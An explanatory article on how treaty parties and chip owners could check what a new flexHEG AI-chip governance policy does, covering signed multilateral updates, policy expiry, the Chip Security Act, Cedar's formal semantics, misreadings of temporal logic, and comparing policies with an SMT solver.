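# How treaty parties and chip owners can check what a new AI chip policy does before accepting it

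## AI chips whose rules can be replaced after sale

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a proposed security system for the chips that train and run large AI models. The design puts a small second processor beside each AI chip and seals both inside a tamper-protected enclosure. The second processor controls which computations the AI chip may carry out. Its rules are software, so governments could agree on new rules, sign them, and send them to chips that companies have already bought and installed.

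David "Davidad" Dalrymple developed the original concept, and the British research agency ARIA commissioned a three-part study of it. In the first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argue that states competing over AI hesitate to restrain their own developers unless they know their rivals are doing the same. Opening their data centres to each other would reveal secrets, and there is no inspector whom all the major powers would trust. A device on the chip would take the inspector's place. The proposal assumes that AI may become as dangerous as nuclear technology, and Petrie and colleagues think a comprehensive agreement is very unlikely unless major states come to believe this.

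A governed chip's policy is the program or set of rules that decides which computations the chip will run (called a "ruleset" in the flexHEG papers). A pushed policy is a signed policy that replaces the one on chips already in use.

### Guarantee processor, enclosure and policy

The small second processor is the guarantee processor. It sits between the AI chip and everything outside it, so it can read the data and instructions that pass in either direction. It can also read part of the chip's internal state, and encrypt and sign whatever leaves. Guarantee processors use signed messages to identify one another. They need to do this because a large training job is spread over thousands of chips, and each processor can read only its own share. The processors have to combine their records before any of them can apply a rule about the whole job.

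The enclosure protects this arrangement from the owner, who holds the chip and may have access to a state's laboratories. If sensors detect an intrusion, the device erases its secrets, including the private key it uses to sign claims. A stricter version also blows microscopic fuses in the AI chip, making it useless. Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

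An owner could use such a device only to prove claims to others, for instance that a model took less than a stated amount of computation to train. The owner could then always decline to prove anything. Under an enforced policy, the guarantee processor instead blocks whatever the policy forbids. The rules under discussion include limits on training computation, required safety tests at intervals during training, and restrictions on which other chips may receive a finished model.

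In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the designers Aarne and Petrie (2025) suspect that a treaty would be more stable if chips only verified compliance and did not enforce the rules. A state that caught its rival cheating could then respond at once, whereas under enforcement its own chips would still be restricted while the rival pulled ahead. Enforcement looks better where a short breach could do catastrophic damage, or where the violator does not fear punishment. It is also the setup in which an update can take something away from owners without their consent, so the content of an update matters most there.

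### Who signs an update

If anyone could replace a chip's rules, the chip could not enforce them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) adapts a method that protects consumer devices, in which the manufacturer signs new firmware (the low-level code that runs a device) with a private key and the device refuses any firmware without a valid signature. FlexHEG replaces the manufacturer with a group of approvers, which are states or other bodies whose signatures count towards authorising a policy. The factory loads the approvers' public keys into each guarantee processor, and the processor accepts an update once *k* of the *n* approvers have signed it.

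Petrie and Aarne give pseudocode for the check. The device first computes a hash of the compiled update, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters a single bit of the file. It then goes through the attached signatures, skipping any from an unknown signer or one it has already counted. It tests each remaining signature against the hash and the signer's public key, and counts those that are valid. The device accepts the update if the count reaches *k* and refuses it if the signatures run out first. No step examines what the update does, so a spelling correction goes through the same check as an update that shuts down half the world's data centres.

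The choice of *k* determines who can block a policy. Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme requires unanimity among a few major states or blocs, with smaller states sharing one collective approver, so every approver has a veto. This prevents any single government from repurposing the chips for its own ends, but it also means that the most risk-tolerant approver sets the level of caution for everyone and that agreement is slow.

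The alternative is to set the threshold *k* below the total number of votes *n*, perhaps with more votes for some states than for others. Blocking an update then takes *n* − *k* + 1 votes. (Aarne and Petrie print *n* − *k*, which is one too few, because with five votes and a threshold of four, an update still passes after one refusal.) A state with fewer than *n* − *k* + 1 votes can end up under a policy it opposed, so Aarne and Petrie expect major states to bargain for a veto.

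Petrie and Aarne would allow different approval thresholds for different changes. For example, a new system might need a supermajority, while changing a number within a range the approvers had already agreed on might need a smaller majority. They would also let an update change the approval process, including the list of approvers and the value of *k*, so an approver that misreads one update could lose its vote on the next.

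### Expiry

After a new policy is signed, the chip's owner still has to install it, and an owner who dislikes it can choose not to. This does no harm where the device only proves claims, because each proof can include the version of the rules behind it. Where the device enforces the policy, the design needs a stronger way than signatures to ensure that the new version is installed.

Aarne and Petrie propose that every update specify its own limited lifetime, which a clock on the device tracks. If the owner has not installed a successor before the lifetime runs out, the device locks down or, in some versions, falls back to a restrictive baseline ruleset. Petrie and Aarne describe another way to make owners update. The chip needs a new licence from time to time, and each licence names the oldest version of the policy that may still run, so an owner who does not install newer policies eventually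 loses the use of the chip. Licences can arrive by any channel, so even a data centre with no internet connection could receive them.

The proposals differ widely in how often a chip's policy would be replaced. The written study mostly uses three months as its example, with perhaps one month for the earliest versions, when bugs are likely and fixes urgent. In *flexHEG*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, Davidad says he wants the authorities to be able to replace policies "every 10 minutes maybe", so that they can respond to an AI emergency. At that rate, a chip could go through about 13,000 policies in three months.

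None of these intervals guarantees the owner time to review a new policy. If the current policy lasts ninety days and the approvers sign its successor on day eighty-five, the owner has five days to study it. Under the licence scheme, the time depends on when the owner last renewed. An owner with a new three-month licence can put off the update for nearly three months, but one whose licence ends tomorrow cannot. With a ten-minute interval, nobody has time to read a policy before it takes effect, so any checking must be automatic or done in advance.

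Expiry also gives leverage to any approver willing to withhold its signature, since a deadlock would eventually shut down every chip. Aarne and Petrie therefore let some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the current policy. If the fraction is small, however, a few approvers could publicly sign a strict new policy, secretly extend the old one, and keep running it in some of their own data centres. Devices on the old policy could not detect that a new one existed. Requiring more signatures for an extension makes this harder but brings back the risk of deadlock. Remote attestation, in which a device signs a statement of the code it is running, helps only with chips that a state admits to having.

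### What exists in late 2026

No one is known to have deployed an updatable, multilateral policy system on AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated the readiness of 20 mechanisms in April. It classed on-chip metering of computation, the group that includes flexHEG, as "requires R&D", meaning plausible but without working prototypes. It found that the international proposals that would rely on such metering were still concepts or in early negotiation, and it cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus another four years for wide deployment. However, Petrie and Aarne mention an early flexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power consumption. A policy would need that measurement as one of its inputs, but the prototype is still far from a system that lets treaty parties replace each other's rules.

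The closest legislation is the American Chip Security Act, which is much simpler. Eight members of the House of Representatives introduced it on 15 May 2025. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) explained that the bill would make companies such as Nvidia build location verification into their chips before exporting them, because export-controlled chips kept turning up in China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version in March 2026. According to the terms quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), this version would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, but periodic audits at the customer's site or location checks by signal could count as one.

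The industry's view of the signal option is unclear. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". On 12 November MIT Technology Review published an interview with Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and a sponsor of the bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had told him in private, but never in writing, that they could implement chip tracking. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) gives some independent support to Foster's side, noting that developers have demonstrated location checks based on signal delay on Nvidia's H100 chips.

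The Chip Security Act's path into law is through the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. The House approved its version of the defence bill on 22 July 2026 (Ripon Advance, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). By then, a move was under way to add the Act and two other export-control measures aimed at China, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) described his approval as the last one the three measures needed and expected the text of the package within days. On 4 December, the Act was therefore close to passage, but its final wording was still to come.

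Even if it passes, the Act will not create anything like a pushed policy. According to *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety's campaign page for the bill, the text forbids backdoors and kill switches, but the clause the page cites only bars anyone from interpreting the Act as requiring them. Under either reading, the Act differs from flexHEG, where, as Petrie and colleagues acknowledge, a chip that needs a current licence for general use has, in effect, a remote off-switch. Foster's next bill would come closer. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he plans to propose in the new year that advanced chips need a licence to operate, with a check before a chip can connect.

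### Two readers of the same policy

If flexHEG chips existed and a new policy arrived for them, at least two kinds of reader would want to know what it does, and they would look for different things.

A counterparty is another party to the agreement, which must judge a policy it did not write. It needs to know whether the policy binds its rival and, if not, whether it still binds the counterparty. Aarne and Petrie describe how a policy could be unfair without naming any party. States with enough votes between them could slow down a type of chip or model used mainly in one country. The sender could also write an exemption to fit its own data centres. To spot either tactic, the counterparty must understand the rule and know a good deal about who owns which chips and what they run on them.

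The owner is the company or state that holds the chips and must run them under the policy. It wants to know which of its jobs will stop and what information will leave its building. The owner may have no vote on the policy. Aarne and Petrie allow that a few multinational companies might have the leverage to negotiate one, but a cloud provider in a small country would probably have, at most, its government's share of a collective approver. An owner without a vote cannot refuse the policy and keep its chips working. It can still protest or plan around the policy, but to do either it needs to know beforehand what the policy will do.

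Dalrymple's talk is mostly a list of requirements, several of which protect the owner. They use the standard division in computer security between confidentiality (nobody can read your data), integrity (nobody can tamper with it) and availability (nobody can erase it or stop you from running a computation). The owner must be assured of confidentiality and integrity whatever future updates contain. The governing authority must keep control over availability whatever the owner tries, even with covert help from a foreign government. The device should also work when data can flow in but not out, and the approvers should be able to change their own quorum and permanently give up some future powers.

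The requirement most relevant to chip owners is that the hardware must not impair availability "except according to transparently disclosed policies". An authority should have no secret way to shut down someone's operation. But Davidad allows a policy to include confidential data, such as material for security evaluations. This is reasonable, since a developer who has seen a test can train a model to pass it. It also means that an owner might read all the public parts of a policy and still not know whether a given model will pass.

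### What legibility means

A disclosed policy is legible to the extent that a party can establish, by its own means, what it will do. Legibility is easily confused with authenticity (the approvers really signed the file), file integrity (nobody has altered it since), and publication (anyone can obtain it). A compiled program on a public website, unaltered and with valid signatures, has all three of those properties, but an owner who downloads it gets a long string of machine instructions and may not be able to tell whether next week's training run will start.

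Legibility is a matter of degree and depends on the reader. A state with many verification engineers can establish more about a program than a small cloud company can. "By its own means" includes hired experts and software tools that the party has reason to trust. It excludes the sender's summary, because relying on the sender's word is not checking. Legibility also doesn't imply consent, since a counterparty may understand a policy perfectly and reject it because of what it understands.

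What the negotiators agreed and what a chip does lie several steps apart, and a party has to check each of them:

1. The agreed text is the rule as negotiators wrote it, in ordinary language. Two delegations can sign the same sentence and mean different things by it.
2. The source code is the programmers' version of that text. It may treat some cases differently from what the text intends, by mistake or on purpose.
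3. The compiled code is what a compiler makes of the source, and few people can read it. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme the approvers' signatures cover a hash of this file, and nothing in the signature ties the file to the source or to the treaty.
4. The code on the chip ought to be the file that the approvers signed. An owner may still be running an older version, or may have tampered with the device.
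5. The behaviour of the chip depends on the code and also on what the guarantee processor can measure.

A rule might limit the computation that goes into one model. A developer could get around it by stopping just below the limit, saving the half-trained model, and loading it again as if it were fresh data. Petrie and Aarne propose a delay, perhaps of three months, before a new job may use unexplained data. With a three-month delay and a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run, a developer who wanted to use 10²⁷ would need well over two years. Without the delay, the same limit would stop few developers who knew this workaround, and a reader who looked only at the number in the rule would not see the difference.

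### An example with two policies

A small example makes these questions concrete. A job is a single computation that somebody wants to run on governed chips. It has four properties that matter to the policy:

- *n*, the number of chips in the job (no longer the number of approvers);
- *F*, the total number of arithmetic operations in the job;
- *R*, the region where the chips are, either A or B;
- whether the job has a licence, meaning a signed permission from an authority.

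The flexHEG designers think a device could establish each of these. Guarantee processors could confirm which other devices they are networked with, which gives *n*. They could estimate the region from the time a signal takes to reach a trusted landmark, and this estimate is usually precise enough to identify a country. Checking a licence is routine because it is a signed file.

The total *F* takes more care because simple addition can count the same operations twice. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. The true total is 3,000, but if the first chip added the incoming total to its own, it would get 5,000. Petrie and Aarne have each processor keep a separate count for every contributing chip, pass the full list along with the data, and retain only the highest count for each chip. A list of a million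 sources takes up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data such chips already exchange.

The chips currently run policy 1. It allows a job if at least one of these conditions holds:

- the job has a licence;
- *n* ≤ 256;
- *F* ≤ 10²⁶.

The approvers now circulate policy 2, which the sender describes as a simplification. It allows a job if at least one of these holds:

- the job has a licence;
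- *R* is A and *F* ≤ 10²⁶;
- *R* is B and *F* ≤ 10²⁵.

The numbers are realistic. Ansari notes that the European Union's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. The counterparty has most of its chips in region B. The owner runs many small clusters and has never needed a licence. Both have the two policies and the sender's one-word description, and the current policy is about to expire.

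## Formal semantics: giving each policy one exact meaning

Policy 1 is easy to apply partly because the line above its list explains that one condition is enough. Many rule formats leave such things to convention, and the convention can decide the verdict. Consider a policy with two rules:

1. Allow any job that has a licence.
2. Block any job with *F* > 10²⁶.

A developer submits a licensed job of 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and both rules apply to it. Many firewalls act on the first rule that matches, which would allow the job. Other systems block any job that a rule prohibits, so they would block this one. An unlicensed job of 10²⁴ operations matches neither rule, so whether it runs depends on the default.

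| Convention | Licensed job, 3 × 10²⁶ | Unlicensed job, 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| First match wins, otherwise block | allow | block |
| First match wins, otherwise allow | allow | allow |
| Any prohibition wins, otherwise block | block | block |
| Any prohibition wins, otherwise allow | block | allow |

The same two lines can be read as four different policies, and a party that has only the text cannot tell which one it is accepting. A formal semantics removes this ambiguity. It is a mathematical definition that gives each policy in a language exactly one meaning, including what happens when rules conflict, when no rule applies, and when a fact is missing.

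For a chip policy, the natural meaning is a function from facts about a job to a verdict. Let *L* be true if the job has a licence. Policy 1 is then:

P₁(*n*, *F*, *R*, *L*) = allow, if *L* is true or *n* ≤ 256 or *F* ≤ 10²⁶; block, otherwise.

Every job gets one verdict. *R* does not appear on the right-hand side, so the owner can see at once that moving a job between regions does not change its verdict.

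Writing the function out also raises the question of when the chip evaluates it, which is easy to miss in the English version. Nobody knows the final value of *F* until the job ends. The chip could require the developer to declare the total in advance and refuse a job of 3 × 10²⁶ operations on the first day. Or it could apply the function to the running count and stop the job when the count passes 10²⁶, but by then the developer has a model trained with 10²⁶ operations. Both versions are consistent with "*F* ≤ 10²⁶", so a full definition has to specify which one applies.

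### Cedar's evaluation rules

Amazon Web Services (AWS) designed the Cedar language for writing rules about who may do what in an online application. Cedar was not designed for AI chips, but its developers have published its definition, their proofs about it and a list of their own bugs. CNCF, a foundation that hosts open-source cloud software, accepted Cedar as an early-stage project in October 2025.

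A Cedar policy is a set of rules that each start with "permit" or "forbid". (Cedar's manuals call each rule a policy.) *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) defines the decision in two steps. Cedar's authorizer first collects every rule that the request satisfies. It then allows the request if they include at least one permit and no forbid, and otherwise denies it. The two-rule policy above therefore blocks both jobs, whatever the order of the rules.

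These conventions are part of the language, so a reader does not have to look them up for each policy, as long as everyone follows them. NVIDIA's *How authorization requests are evaluated* describes a service that uses Cedar conditions but resolves conflicts between permit and forbid by a configurable priority, so an auditor of that service needs its configuration as well as its rules.

Policy 1 fits into one Cedar rule:

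```
permit(principal, action == Action::"runJob", resource)
when {
  context.licensed ||
  context.chips <= 256 ||
  context.petaOps <= 100000000000
};
```

The symbol `||` means "or", and `context` holds the facts about the job. The last condition counts in units of 10¹⁵ operations because Cedar's 64-bit integers cannot hold a number as large as 10²⁶.

### Missing facts and errors

If Cedar hits an error while evaluating a rule, it ignores that rule and decides from the others. One Cloud Please's blog post *Cedar* (2023) gives an example of how this can go wrong. One rule permits all connections, and another forbids connections to an administrators' endpoint unless the field `viaAdminNetwork` is true. When a connection comes from outside the admin network, the application omits the field instead of setting it to false. The second rule then causes an error, so Cedar ignores it and allows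 the connection.

Policy 1 could have the same problem. Its author could write it as above, or as a general permission plus a prohibition on unlicensed jobs that exceed both limits. Both versions give the same result for every job when all the facts are present. But if the operation counter breaks during an unlicensed job on 5,000 chips and reports nothing, the results differ. Under the first version, the chip blocks the job because no rule permits it. Under the second, the chip runs the job because it can't establish that the job exceeds both limits, so the prohibition doesn't take effect. An owner could therefore evade the second version just by breaking the counter.

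Even the order of conditions within a rule can change the result. Cedar evaluates `||` from left to right and stops at the first true condition. If the licence field is missing, a 12-chip job fails under the rule above, but it would pass if the chip count came first.

Cedar includes a validator that catches many of these mistakes. It checks the rules against a schema, which lists the fields and types that a request can contain. It rejects a rule that reads an optional field without checking that the field is there. According to Cedar's documentation, the software cannot detect a misspelling such as `Uzer` for `User` without a schema, because both are well-formed names. Treaty parties would therefore have to agree on the schema as well as the rules.

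### The Lean model and the production code

AWS maintains two versions of Cedar's core. One is a model written in Lean, a programming language with a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a mathematical proof). This model defines the Cedar language, and anyone can run it on a request to get the verdict. Real applications use the other version, written in Rust, to make decisions. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,673 lines for the Lean model and 15,693 for the Rust code.

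They proved seven properties of the model:

- If a request satisfies any forbid rule, Cedar denies it.
- If it satisfies no permit rule, Cedar denies it.
- If Cedar allows a request, the request satisfied some permit rule.
- Neither the order of the rules nor duplicates affect the decision.
- Cedar can save time by evaluating only the rules relevant to a request, without changing the decision.
- A rule that passes the validator never causes a type error.
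- Evaluation always finishes.

The first property would be useful to a counterparty because it means nobody can cancel a prohibition by adding permissions elsewhere in the policy, though they could still delete the prohibition. The sixth was the hardest to prove, taking 18 person-days according to AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development*. While working on the proofs, the developers found four bugs in the validator, one of which could make it run forever.

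The proofs are about the Lean model, and nobody has proved that the Rust code matches it. Instead, the developers generate millions of random policies and requests, run both programs on them, and compare the answers. Each test runs for six hours a day. Disselkoen and colleagues report that this method and related random tests found 21 bugs. In one case the two programs measured the length of a text differently, and the developers dropped the feature before release. Some of the bugs were in the model, which once rejected a valid way of writing an internet address.

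Random testing also missed bugs. It never generated an input that triggered an error in the Rust code for `in`, the operator that tests whether something belongs to a group. A chip policy might use `in` to check whether a chip belongs to an approved data centre. The parser, which turns the written rule into the structure that Cedar evaluates, has no Lean model, and the tests did not catch that it accepted some malformed policies. This matters for legibility because the proofs apply to the structure rather than the text that a counterparty reads.

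*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) extended the proofs to the tools that analyse and compare Cedar policies. The proofs took 505 person-hours, compared with 158 for the models. They assume that the data contain every object the policy mentions and that the external solver is correct. Torlak also reports that adding dates and durations to Cedar's formal definition took 26 days, partly because the written proposal was ambiguous. Programmers wrote that proposal for other programmers, so negotiators' drafts will probably be more ambiguous.

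### Treaty words that need a definition

A proof about a policy language cannot show that a rule matches what the negotiators agreed to. Someone must first define the terms of the agreement, and the parties may want different definitions.

The value of *F* depends on what counts as part of a "training run". Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10²⁵ operations on training a model and another 4 × 10²⁵ on generating practice material for it. If the generation counts, *F* is 1.2 × 10²⁶ and policy 1 blocks the job, assuming it is unlicensed and uses more than 256 chips. If it does not count, *F* is 8 × 10²⁵ and the job goes ahead. The formula is equally exact under both definitions, but a state whose developers rely on generated data will want the one that excludes generation.

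"Phoning home" could mean sending any message to the outside, or depending on outside contact at all. A chip whose licence arrives on a drive by courier phones home only in the second sense, because it sends nothing out but stops working when the deliveries stop.

The same arrangement complicates any ban on a "kill switch". One definition is that some party can send a message that stops a working chip. A broader one is that some party can make the chip stop, whether by acting or by refusing to act. A chip with an expiring licence has a kill switch only under the broader definition. Petrie and colleagues would also let the update interval change, so a switch that takes three months to stop a chip could later take a day.

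Writing formulas raises these disputes before the signing. Negotiators may not welcome that, since vague wording sometimes allows them to agree. But a chip cannot run vague wording, so a programmer will choose any definition the negotiators leave open.

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) suggests a way to find disputed words early. Participants in its study read a policy and a case, then judge whether the policy permits or prohibits the case. Two delegations could do the same with a list of borderline jobs, then define the terms that led them to different answers.

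Some words may never get a satisfactory definition. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026), a proposal for public control of AI agents through compute budgets, divides verification into one part that attests to facts, such as how much computation ran, and another that judges what the facts mean. It also allows challenges to a finding of harm. A treaty body could rule on disputed training runs in a similar way, but the chip would need a default verdict until the ruling.

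### Clear rules over opaque measurements

Even with agreed definitions, the chip can apply P₁ only to measurements of the job. The verdict is P₁(*m*(job)), where *m* stands for all the counters, location checks and clocks. A reader who understands P₁ perfectly but knows nothing about *m* therefore cannot predict the verdict.

This division is especially sharp in Cedar. AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* explains that Cedar rules contain no loops and cannot change stored data, partly so that people can consider the rules in any order. A Cedar-like chip policy would be readable and a few lines long, but it could not keep a running total, so other software would have to do the difficult work of counting operations across thousands of chips and supply *F*.

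That other software can change the verdict. AI chips often multiply two numbers and add a third in a single step. A large unlicensed job with 6 × 10²⁵ such steps is within the limit if each step counts as one operation, but over it if each counts as two. A software update could switch between these conventions without changing the text of policy 1, so the approvers have to review the measuring code too.

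Location estimates are also uncertain, because a slow connection delays a signal just as distance does. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so one unexplained millisecond on a round trip leaves up to 100 kilometres in doubt. Under policy 2, an unlicensed site near the border between A and B could therefore face either of two limits that differ by a factor of ten. Whether a licence has expired also depends on a measurement, the time on the chip's clock.

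According to Cedar's security documentation, application developers are responsible for protecting the data used in a decision from attackers. This is harder than usual for a governed chip because the most likely attacker is the owner, who controls the chip's power and network.

The parties could regain some precision by agreeing on a maximum error. Suppose they establish that the counter is always within 5% of the true total. An unlicensed job on more than 256 chips is certain to run if *F* is at most 9.5 × 10²⁵, and certain to be over the limit if *F* is above 1.06 × 10²⁶. Between those values, nobody can predict the verdict from the rule alone.

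### Do people read formal rules correctly?

An exact meaning helps only if readers understand it correctly. Many proposed chip rules concern the order of events, such as requiring a safety test before further training. Linear temporal logic (LTL), a standard notation for such rules, adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic.

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied how people misunderstand LTL. They first collected questions and typical mistakes from 90 students on a university logic course. They then tested two later classes and a group of researchers, 22 of whom worked at least partly in formal methods. These are the shares of wrong answers in the two translation tasks:

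| Group | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always". An LTL formula for the rule "if a job has passed 10²⁵ operations, it has passed a safety test" applies only to the first moment unless it starts with "always". At that moment the job has not performed any operations, so every job satisfies the formula. In each of these three groups, at least one answer to every writing question was missing "always".

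People can misread "until" in two ways. In LTL, "the job stays below 10²⁵ operations until it passes the test" requires the job to pass the test eventually, so a small job that never takes the test breaks the rule. Half of the 2021 students and nine of the eleven 2022 students missed this requirement when they translated formulas into English. Other people think the first condition must end when the second begins. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) presents this reading alongside the correct one.

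These error rates probably overstate the difficulty of an average rule, because Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had produced many mistakes in the first round. But lack of training is unlikely to explain the researchers' mistakes. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues also found mistakes among experts using a version of the logic for sequences that end, as training jobs do (*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*). *STL* (2023), whose participants included people without formal training, concluded that temporal-logic rules are not inherently interpretable to humans and that experts overestimate how readable the rules are.

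Better tools seem to help. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), participants with no training in logic used a guided interface to ask formal questions about a program's behaviour, and about 90% succeeded on four of the six tasks. However, they were exploring a program that nobody had designed to mislead them.

Rules without time operators can be confusing too. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) asked 41 people to compare two cloud access policies that looked different but granted the same access. Only 18 saw that the change added no access, and only 16 saw that it removed none. When a tool summarised what the policies meant, participants' average confidence rose from 2.8 to 4.0 out of 5 and average time fell from 186 to 106 seconds. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so practice may explain part of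 the gain in speed.

### Language models as translators

A party without logicians could ask a language model what a policy means. Most recent research studies the reverse task, translating English into rules. *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (2026) tested models on turning plain requests into policy changes and found accuracies from 24.2% to 96.9%. Only the most capable models handled abstract requests reliably. The strongest models tested included GPT-4.1, from 2025, so current models would probably do better.

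*RAISE* (2026) trains models to write Cedar policies, and *AutoCedar* (2026) gives a model feedback from a formal checker while it writes them. Testing whether a model has captured the intended rule requires a correct answer to compare with. *AutoCedar* therefore built 200 cases from formal specifications. A compiler turned the specifications into Cedar and a language model rewrote them in English, so each English text had a correct translation from the start. A treaty sentence has no formal original, and a model that translates it has to pick one side's interpretation.

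Someone also has to check the translation. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) chose the policy language Rego because its readable syntax should let non-technical users do this, but the human studies give some reason to doubt that they can. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) uses back-translation, where a model translates the formal rule back into English and the result is compared with the original. This can miss an error that the model makes in both directions. For example, if the model misreads "until" the same way each time, the English will match the original even though the formal rule is wrong.

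Field names can also mislead, especially when the sender is a rival. Cedar's semantics do not tie the field `licensed` to an actual licence. The sender's measuring code could set it to true for every chip in the sender's own data centres, and a person or model who relied on the name would misdescribe the rule.

People did better in the LTL study when they judged concrete cases. When asked whether a particular sequence of events satisfied a formula, the 2021 students showed a misconception in 64 of 513 answers, the 2022 students in 14 of 99, and the researchers in 4 of 116. An executable definition like Cedar's Lean model makes this kind of check easy because it returns the verdict for any job described to it. An owner can test next month's planned jobs this way and learn most of what it needs to know. The check helps a counterparty less, because it cares about its rival's jobs and cannot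 list them.

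## Comparing an old policy with a new one

A counterparty that receives a new policy has already studied the current one, so it mainly needs to know which jobs the new policy would treat differently.

Comparing the two texts line by line, as programmers do, shows what the author edited, which may have little to do with what the chip will do. Changing "*n* ≤ 256" to "*n* ≥ 256" in policy 1 alters one character and lifts the computation limit from every job on 256 chips or more. Rewriting policy 1 as a general permission plus a prohibition, however, replaces the whole text without changing any verdict, as long as all the facts are present.

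Small edits with large effects also occur in practice. In *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, Backes, Bolignano and colleagues compare two policies for an Amazon message queue that differ by one prefix. The policy without the prefix accepts messages only from a named source. Adding the prefix makes the rule check the source only if the request states one, so anybody can send messages by leaving the source out.

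### Semantic difference

The semantic difference between two policies *P* and *Q* is the set of inputs on which they disagree:

D(*P*, *Q*) = { *x* : *P*(*x*) ≠ *Q*(*x*) }

For the example policies, an input *x* consists of a job's *n*, *F* and *R*, and whether the job has a licence. Two policies are equivalent if D is empty. *Q* is at least as strict as *P* if *P* allows every job that *Q* allows. The two are incomparable if each allows some job that the other blocks.

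These definitions depend on which inputs are possible. For example, the two versions of policy 1 are no longer equivalent if a broken counter can leave *F* blank. The parties therefore have to agree on the possible inputs before they can judge whether two policies are equivalent.

Policies 1 and 2 are simple enough to compare by hand. Both allow every licensed job, so only unlicensed jobs can change. The thresholds in the two policies divide those into twelve kinds:

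| Unlicensed job | *F* ≤ 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ < *F* ≤ 10²⁶ | *F* > 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A, *n* ≤ 256 | allow | allow | **newly blocked** |
| Region A, *n* > 256 | allow | allow | block |
| Region B, *n* ≤ 256 | allow | **newly blocked** | **newly blocked** |
| Region B, *n* > 256 | allow | **newly blocked** | block |

Policy 1 blocks only unlicensed jobs with *F* above 10²⁶. Policy 2 blocks all of those jobs too, so it is at least as strict as policy 1.

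The four changed cells come from two edits. One lowers the limit for unlicensed jobs in region B from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵. The other removes the exemption for small clusters, so an unlicensed job on 256 chips or fewer can no longer exceed 10²⁶ in either region.

To see how much each edit matters, suppose that a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. A cluster of 256 chips would need more than twelve years to reach 10²⁶ operations, so removing the exemption would affect hardly anyone. But 10,000 chips would reach 10²⁵ in about twelve days, so the lower limit in region B would stop large training runs in their second week. Faster chips would change how much these edits matter, even if the policies stayed the same. With chips ten times as fast, the small cluster would pass 10²⁶ in about fifteen months, and losing the exemption would start to matter.

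Nearly all of the burden would fall on the counterparty, because most of its chips are in region B. A verdict of "stricter" could mislead it by suggesting that policy 2 restrains everybody. Separate verdicts for each region would not help, because policy 2 is stricter in both. The owner has less to worry about, since one of its small clusters in region B would need about fifteen months to reach the new limit, unless the guarantee processors treat several clusters that exchange data as a single job.

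### Asking a solver

Real policies have too many conditions for a table. An SMT solver is a program that finds values satisfying a logical formula or proves that none exist. (The letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories", where the theories are bodies of rules such as arithmetic.) This query asks for a job that policy 1 allows and policy 2 blocks:

```
(declare-const licensed Bool)
(declare-const inA Bool)      ; false means region B
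(declare-const n Int)         ; number of chips
(declare-const F Real)        ; in units of 10^24 operations
(assert (and (>= n 1) (>= F 0.0)))

(define-fun P1 () Bool
  (or licensed (<= n 256) (<= F 100.0)))
(define-fun P2 () Bool
  (or licensed
      (and inA (<= F 100.0))
      (and (not inA) (<= F 10.0))))

(assert (and P1 (not P2)))
(check-sat)
(get-model)
```

The solver can cover infinitely many jobs because it works with the comparisons in the formula, such as `F <= 10`, instead of trying jobs one at a time. It treats each comparison as a statement that may be true or false and looks for a combination of true and false values that makes the whole formula true. It then uses arithmetic to discard impossible combinations, such as `F` being both below 10 and above 100.

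One possible answer is an unlicensed job in region B with *n* = 1 and *F* = 11. This is a counterexample to the claim that policy 2 blocks nothing new, and anyone can confirm it by applying both policies by hand. It is also a silly job, since one chip would need about 350 years to perform 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. The query contained nothing about time. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, a chip performs about 0.0315 × 10²⁴ operations a year, so one more line restricts the search to jobs that can finish within a year:

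```
(assert (<= F (* 0.0315 (to_real n))))
```

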